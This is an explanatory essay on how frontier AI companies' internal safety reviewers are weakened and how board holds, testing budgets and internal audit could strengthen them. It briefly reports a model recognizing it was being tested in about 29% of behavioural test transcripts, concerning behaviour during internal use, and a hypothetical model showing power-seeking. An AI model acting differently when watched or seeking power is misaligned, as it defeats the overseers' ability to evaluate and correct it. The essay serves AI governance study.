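Google does not disclose what its Launch Review forum asks developers to change, and no known public record from Meta or xAI connects a reviewer's finding to a change in a frontier model. Outsiders can therefore apply the test in some detail to one OpenAI release and in part to a few other decisions, but not to any company's releases as a whole.

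## What weakens internal reviewers and what could strengthen them

Blocked releases are too rare for their number to show how much power a company's reviewers have. Individual cases are more useful because they show what hindered the reviewers.

| What weakens reviewers | Example |
|---|---|
| Management has the last word | OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| The launch date comes before the review | OpenAI invited staff to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began |
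| Reviewers own company stock | Departing OpenAI employees once risked their vested equity if they criticized the company |
| The company writes its own thresholds and can revise them | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026 |
| A rival's release can justify weaker safeguards | OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements since April 2025 |
| Safety staff leave | xAI lost several people from a very small team |
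| Models can recognize tests | Anthropic found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests of Mythos Preview |
| Staff use a model before the review is complete | The most concerning behavior of Mythos Preview appeared during internal use |

Of the possible influences on reviewers, company stock has the least evidence behind it. There is no known case of a reviewer approving a model to protect the value of their own shares, and a single delay would hardly affect that value. If a reviewer holds $1 million of stock in a company worth $500 billion, a delay that costs the company $50 million lowers the value of the reviewer's stock by about $100. The loss would be much larger if investors took the delay as a sign of deeper trouble. The most serious threat, however, is that the company could take the shares away, as OpenAI's old contract terms allowed.

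People leave partly because of the other problems. Jan Leike, for example, publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left. Each departure can also weaken the next objection, since the people who remain may have seen fewer launches and be less inclined to argue.

When a model can recognize tests, a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. After 1,000 clean runs, a reviewer can normally put the true failure rate below about 0.3%. If the reviewer discards 29% of the runs because the model may have known it was being tested, 710 remain and the limit rises to about 0.42%. That increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that testers can spot every case of recognition. If they can't, the reviewer and the launch manager have no agreed way to judge how much the tests prove, and whoever has final authority over the release decides.

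Internal use of a model before release is a problem because most outside checks happen too late to cover it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external testing largely leaves out the risks of such use. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it reported that the testing finished after a period of broad use by staff. OpenAI later announced, in September 2026, that a model must pass the company's own alignment tests before staff can use it.

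### Thresholds that companies can move

A reviewer can object more easily if the company has already written down what would be unacceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of 12 companies' policies included conditions for halting a deployment. All 12 also explained how the company might update the policy.

Some companies have revised their safety frameworks in ways that make it harder for reviewers to object. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared versions from two companies that revised theirs during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI speeding up AI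 research enough to cross a threshold, but its next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A reviewer who measured a pace 2.1 times the old one could have cited the number in the earlier version, but under the later one would have to argue that the increase was large enough to count as "substantially accelerating".

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may change a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly chosen. But neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason. Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its promise to pause, so critics could at least respond to its reasons.

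The rival-release clauses can weaken a threshold even if the company never revises it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that critics said the clause OpenAI added in April 2025 would encourage a race to the bottom, though other experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories. Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might no longer qualify once a competitor's model could enable the same scenario. Google DeepMind added a similar comparison with competitors in its 2025 revision. Anthropic had an early version of the clause but also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it.

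These clauses make the most sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If one company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the damage is just as great even if a rival's agent is equally reckless, and the rival's agent may break into a different hospital.

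The clauses can also reinforce one another. Suppose one company blocks 99% of dangerous requests and its competitor blocks 90%. The first relaxes its safeguards to 90%, citing the competitor. When the competitor's reviewers later ask for 99%, their managers can reply that nobody else does that. However, Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That concern is real, but it could also be a reason to require a higher body's approval before anyone uses the clause, as Anthropic now does.

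### Why a company might release too early

A company can have good reasons to overrule its reviewers even if it believes everything they say. Imagine a delay that would cost the company $50 million and eliminate the risk of a serious failure. The failure would do $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers.

Suppose waiting would lose a company $50 million, while a failure after release would lose it $1 billion and do $10 billion of harm in total, including harm to other people. The company gains by releasing now whenever the chance of failure is below 5%. If it counted the total harm, it would release only when the chance was below 0.5%. At a 2% chance, the company expects to lose $20 million by releasing and $50 million by waiting, so it releases, even though the expected total harm is $200 million.

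In this example, the chief executive and the reviewer can both be honest and careful, agree that the risk is 2%, and still disagree about the launch, because they are counting different losses. More testing won't settle that disagreement unless it moves the estimate below 0.5% or above 5%.

The example leaves out several things:

- The public may benefit from an earlier release. If a delay cost users $150 million in useful work, its total cost would be $200 million, and the line that counts everyone's losses would rise from 0.5% to 2%.
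- Some of the company's $50 million may go to a competitor. That isn't a loss to society, so it would push the same line back down.
- A delay may remove only part of the risk. If it removed half, both lines would double, to 10% and 1%.
- Nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe precisely enough to tell 0.4% from 4%, so an optimistic manager has plenty of room to choose a convenient figure.

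The company's share of the harm could also be larger than a tenth. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes were visible and embarrassing, and investors may react less to harm that falls on strangers and is hard to trace to a model. Legal liability would work more reliably than investor reactions. If the company in the example had to pay for half the harm, it would gain from an immediate release only when the risk was below 1%.

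### How outsiders rate the companies

Two organizations regularly score the arrangements meant to keep these incentives in check. For SaferAI, a French nonprofit, Stelling and her colleagues assessed 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice and 100% is exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reported on an earlier edition. The criteria for risk governance cover decision-makers, the people who can challenge them, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

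The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies from A to F. The experts used public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. They chose how much weight to give each of 37 indicators within its category.

| Company | SaferAI, risk governance | Future of Life Institute, governance, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, governance, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, 2026 |
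|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | A- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | C- | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | D | C- | C |
| Meta | 15% | D- | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | C- | F | D |

The 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Both the evidence and the panel changed somewhat between the years, so small changes in grades mean little. Those differences are less likely to explain xAI's fall from C- to F.

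Neither rating directly measures whether a reviewer can stop a launch. Three of the four indicators behind the institute's governance grade concern whistleblowing, so Anthropic's B mostly reflects how safely its staff can report problems. Decision-making authority counts toward the institute's separate grade for safety frameworks. SaferAI covers decision-making authority more fully but scores only what companies have published. It scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

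This helps to explain why xAI scores above Google DeepMind in one rating and below it in the other. xAI promised in writing to protect whistleblowers, and SaferAI gave it 75% for that. Google lost points because it had replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". The experts also considered what the companies had done, and Google DeepMind probably had more people reviewing its models.

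The individual scores are more informative than the totals. OpenAI gets 90% for its Safety Advisory Group and 90% for its board committee, but nothing for an executive risk officer. Anthropic gets 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer but only 10% for an advisory committee, so each company could copy what the other does better. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would reach 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so most of the missing practices already exist somewhere in the industry.

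The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It criticized Meta for giving its board no specified power over deployment decisions.

### Remedies inside the company

Reviewers with a direct line to the board can take an objection past the launch manager, but the directors may make the same calculation as the chief executive. If they answer only to shareholders, they too will release the model in the example at a risk of 2%. Directors with a duty to the public, or trustees with no financial stake, have a reason to use the stricter threshold.

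The reviewers also need a budget that the launch manager can't cut. A company could set aside a fixed share of what it spends on training a model for independent testing, perhaps 1%, or $10 million on a $1 billion training project. That money would pay for large comparisons like the one needed to show that a new model is slightly less honest than the last. It wouldn't have helped JPMorgan's validators much in January 2012, because they were mainly short of time.

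A minimum testing time deals with that problem more directly. The period should start when reviewers receive the version the company intends to release, since otherwise they could spend most of it testing an earlier version. Such a rule would have helped OpenAI's testers in May 2024, provided that the release also had to wait until they had finished.

Bank regulators suggested in 2011 that validators' pay should depend on the quality of their work. An AI company could do the same for its reviewers and stop paying them launch bonuses. A $50,000 bonus for shipping on time would influence a reviewer far more than the $100 loss on stock in the earlier example. The company should also promise never to take back vested shares from someone who raises a safety concern.

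The strongest remedy would let a reviewer place a hold that only the board can lift, through a written decision signed by the directors who restarted the launch. Under such a rule, an executive who wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 would have had to persuade those directors first.

The power to block releases could make reviewers too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that arrived late. Requiring reviewers to state a condition for lifting each hold, and directors to decide within a week, would limit unnecessary delays. The board shouldn't have to rule on every change to a chatbot's personality. A senior executive outside the product team could handle holds on minor updates, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

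A hold also needs a technical lock. Without one, a partner that already has the model can deploy it anyway, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India.

Requiring the company to publish any overruled objection within 30 days of a release, without details that would help an attacker, would also change its incentives. After a failure, injured people could use the objection in court to show that managers had known about the risk. If that raised the share of the harm the company pays for from a tenth to a fifth, it would gain from releasing only if the chance of failure were below 2.5%, instead of 5%. But its lawyers might then discourage reviewers from writing anything down, so the company would need to require a written recommendation for every model, including those reviewers approve.

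Companies have been reluctant to guarantee independence even to outside evaluators. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with those evaluators' findings.

### What an internal audit function would add

Internal auditors would check whether the company lets the reviewers who judge its models do their job. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

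In his paper on the three lines of defense, Schuett also proposed who should lead each line at an AI company. A single executive, such as the chief technology officer, would be responsible for the first line. A chief risk officer would lead the second and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. For the third line, large technology companies would need to teach some of their existing auditors about AI, while smaller laboratories would have to create an audit function.

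Schuett advised companies against making their technical safety teams part of the second line, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. That advice is hard to follow at a frontier developer, where few other people could tell whether a strange test result matters. As a reasonable compromise, the safety team could run the tests and give its opinion, while a risk officer holds the power to stop the launch.

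The chief risk officer would tell the directors how large a risk is, and the head of audit would tell them how much to trust that estimate. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. Auditors could also take complaints. For example, if an engineer thought a model was showing signs of seeking power, and a research lead threatened to fire them for saying so, an auditor could bring the matter to the board without involving the research lead.

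Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and interfere least with development. They would cover release gates, escalation and overrides, which are the main concern here. For example, an auditor could check whether each of the last ten releases had a signed approval, when the reviewers received the final version, and what happened to their objections.

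A company can pass such an audit and still be unsafe. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents, but it had not fixed known security flaws. So auditors also need to test some of the safeguards themselves.

Timing limits what auditors can do before a launch. Major models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. Even a rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. Auditors are therefore better suited to finding out why past reviews were rushed than to deciding whether the next model is safe.

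Some evidence suggests that internal audit works, but it comes from other industries. In one survey that Schuett cites, 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample was small, the survey measured opinion, and risks at AI laboratories change at a different speed from those at most multinationals.

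### Objections to stronger reviewers

Qualified reviewers are scarce because few people know both AI and auditing, and companies already compete for the specialists who test models. Money isn't the main obstacle, since 20 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic earned in less than an hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can work around the shortage by hiring ordinary auditors for the governance work and bringing in outside specialists for the technical parts. Gomez and colleagues find that this mix offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security, although it takes more coordination.

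Independence can also leave reviewers too far from the work to understand it. A company could recruit them from its research teams, but they might then have to judge safeguards they helped design. A waiting period before they review their former team's work would reduce this conflict of interest. The company should also guarantee reviewers access to early versions of the model, test logs and the people who trained it, so that they can follow the work without sitting with the developers.

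Capture is harder to prevent because senior managers can influence an independent team informally, by praising cooperative reviewers or leaving difficult ones out of meetings. Giving the board control over hiring and firing the heads of risk and audit would help, as JPMorgan did with its chief risk officer after its trading loss. Rotating outside auditors would also help, since they have less to gain from staying friendly with any one executive. But a board can defeat both measures by choosing compliant people.

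Managers will care most about the objection that reviews delay releases. If reviewers need three weeks with the final version and a company releases a model every 110 days, the review takes up almost a fifth of the cycle. Much of the testing can happen earlier, on snapshots, so that reviewers can spend the final weeks checking what has changed. A company can also keep an already tested version ready to launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some delay will remain, and it will also hurt the public if the model finds security flaws or helps doctors. That is a reason to match the length of a review to the danger, so that a minor update takes days and a much more capable model takes months.

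The hardest objection for a company to answer on its own is that nobody outside can make it keep these rules. A bank that ignored its validators had to worry about the next regulatory examination, but an AI company's board can abolish a reviewer's veto at its next meeting. The company could make that harder by putting the veto in its corporate charter or by requiring the consent of a body such as Anthropic's trust to remove it. It could also publish the veto rule as part of its safety framework, in which case breaking the rule could lead to a penalty in California.

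Schuett doubts that voluntary measures will be enough and expects that frontier developers will eventually need regulation. This might include a requirement to have an internal audit function, which banks in Europe already face. A legally required auditor is harder to dismiss than one the chief executive chose to hire, but still reports to the company's own board. If the board agrees with management, a reviewer's objection goes no further unless a regulator has the right to ask for it.
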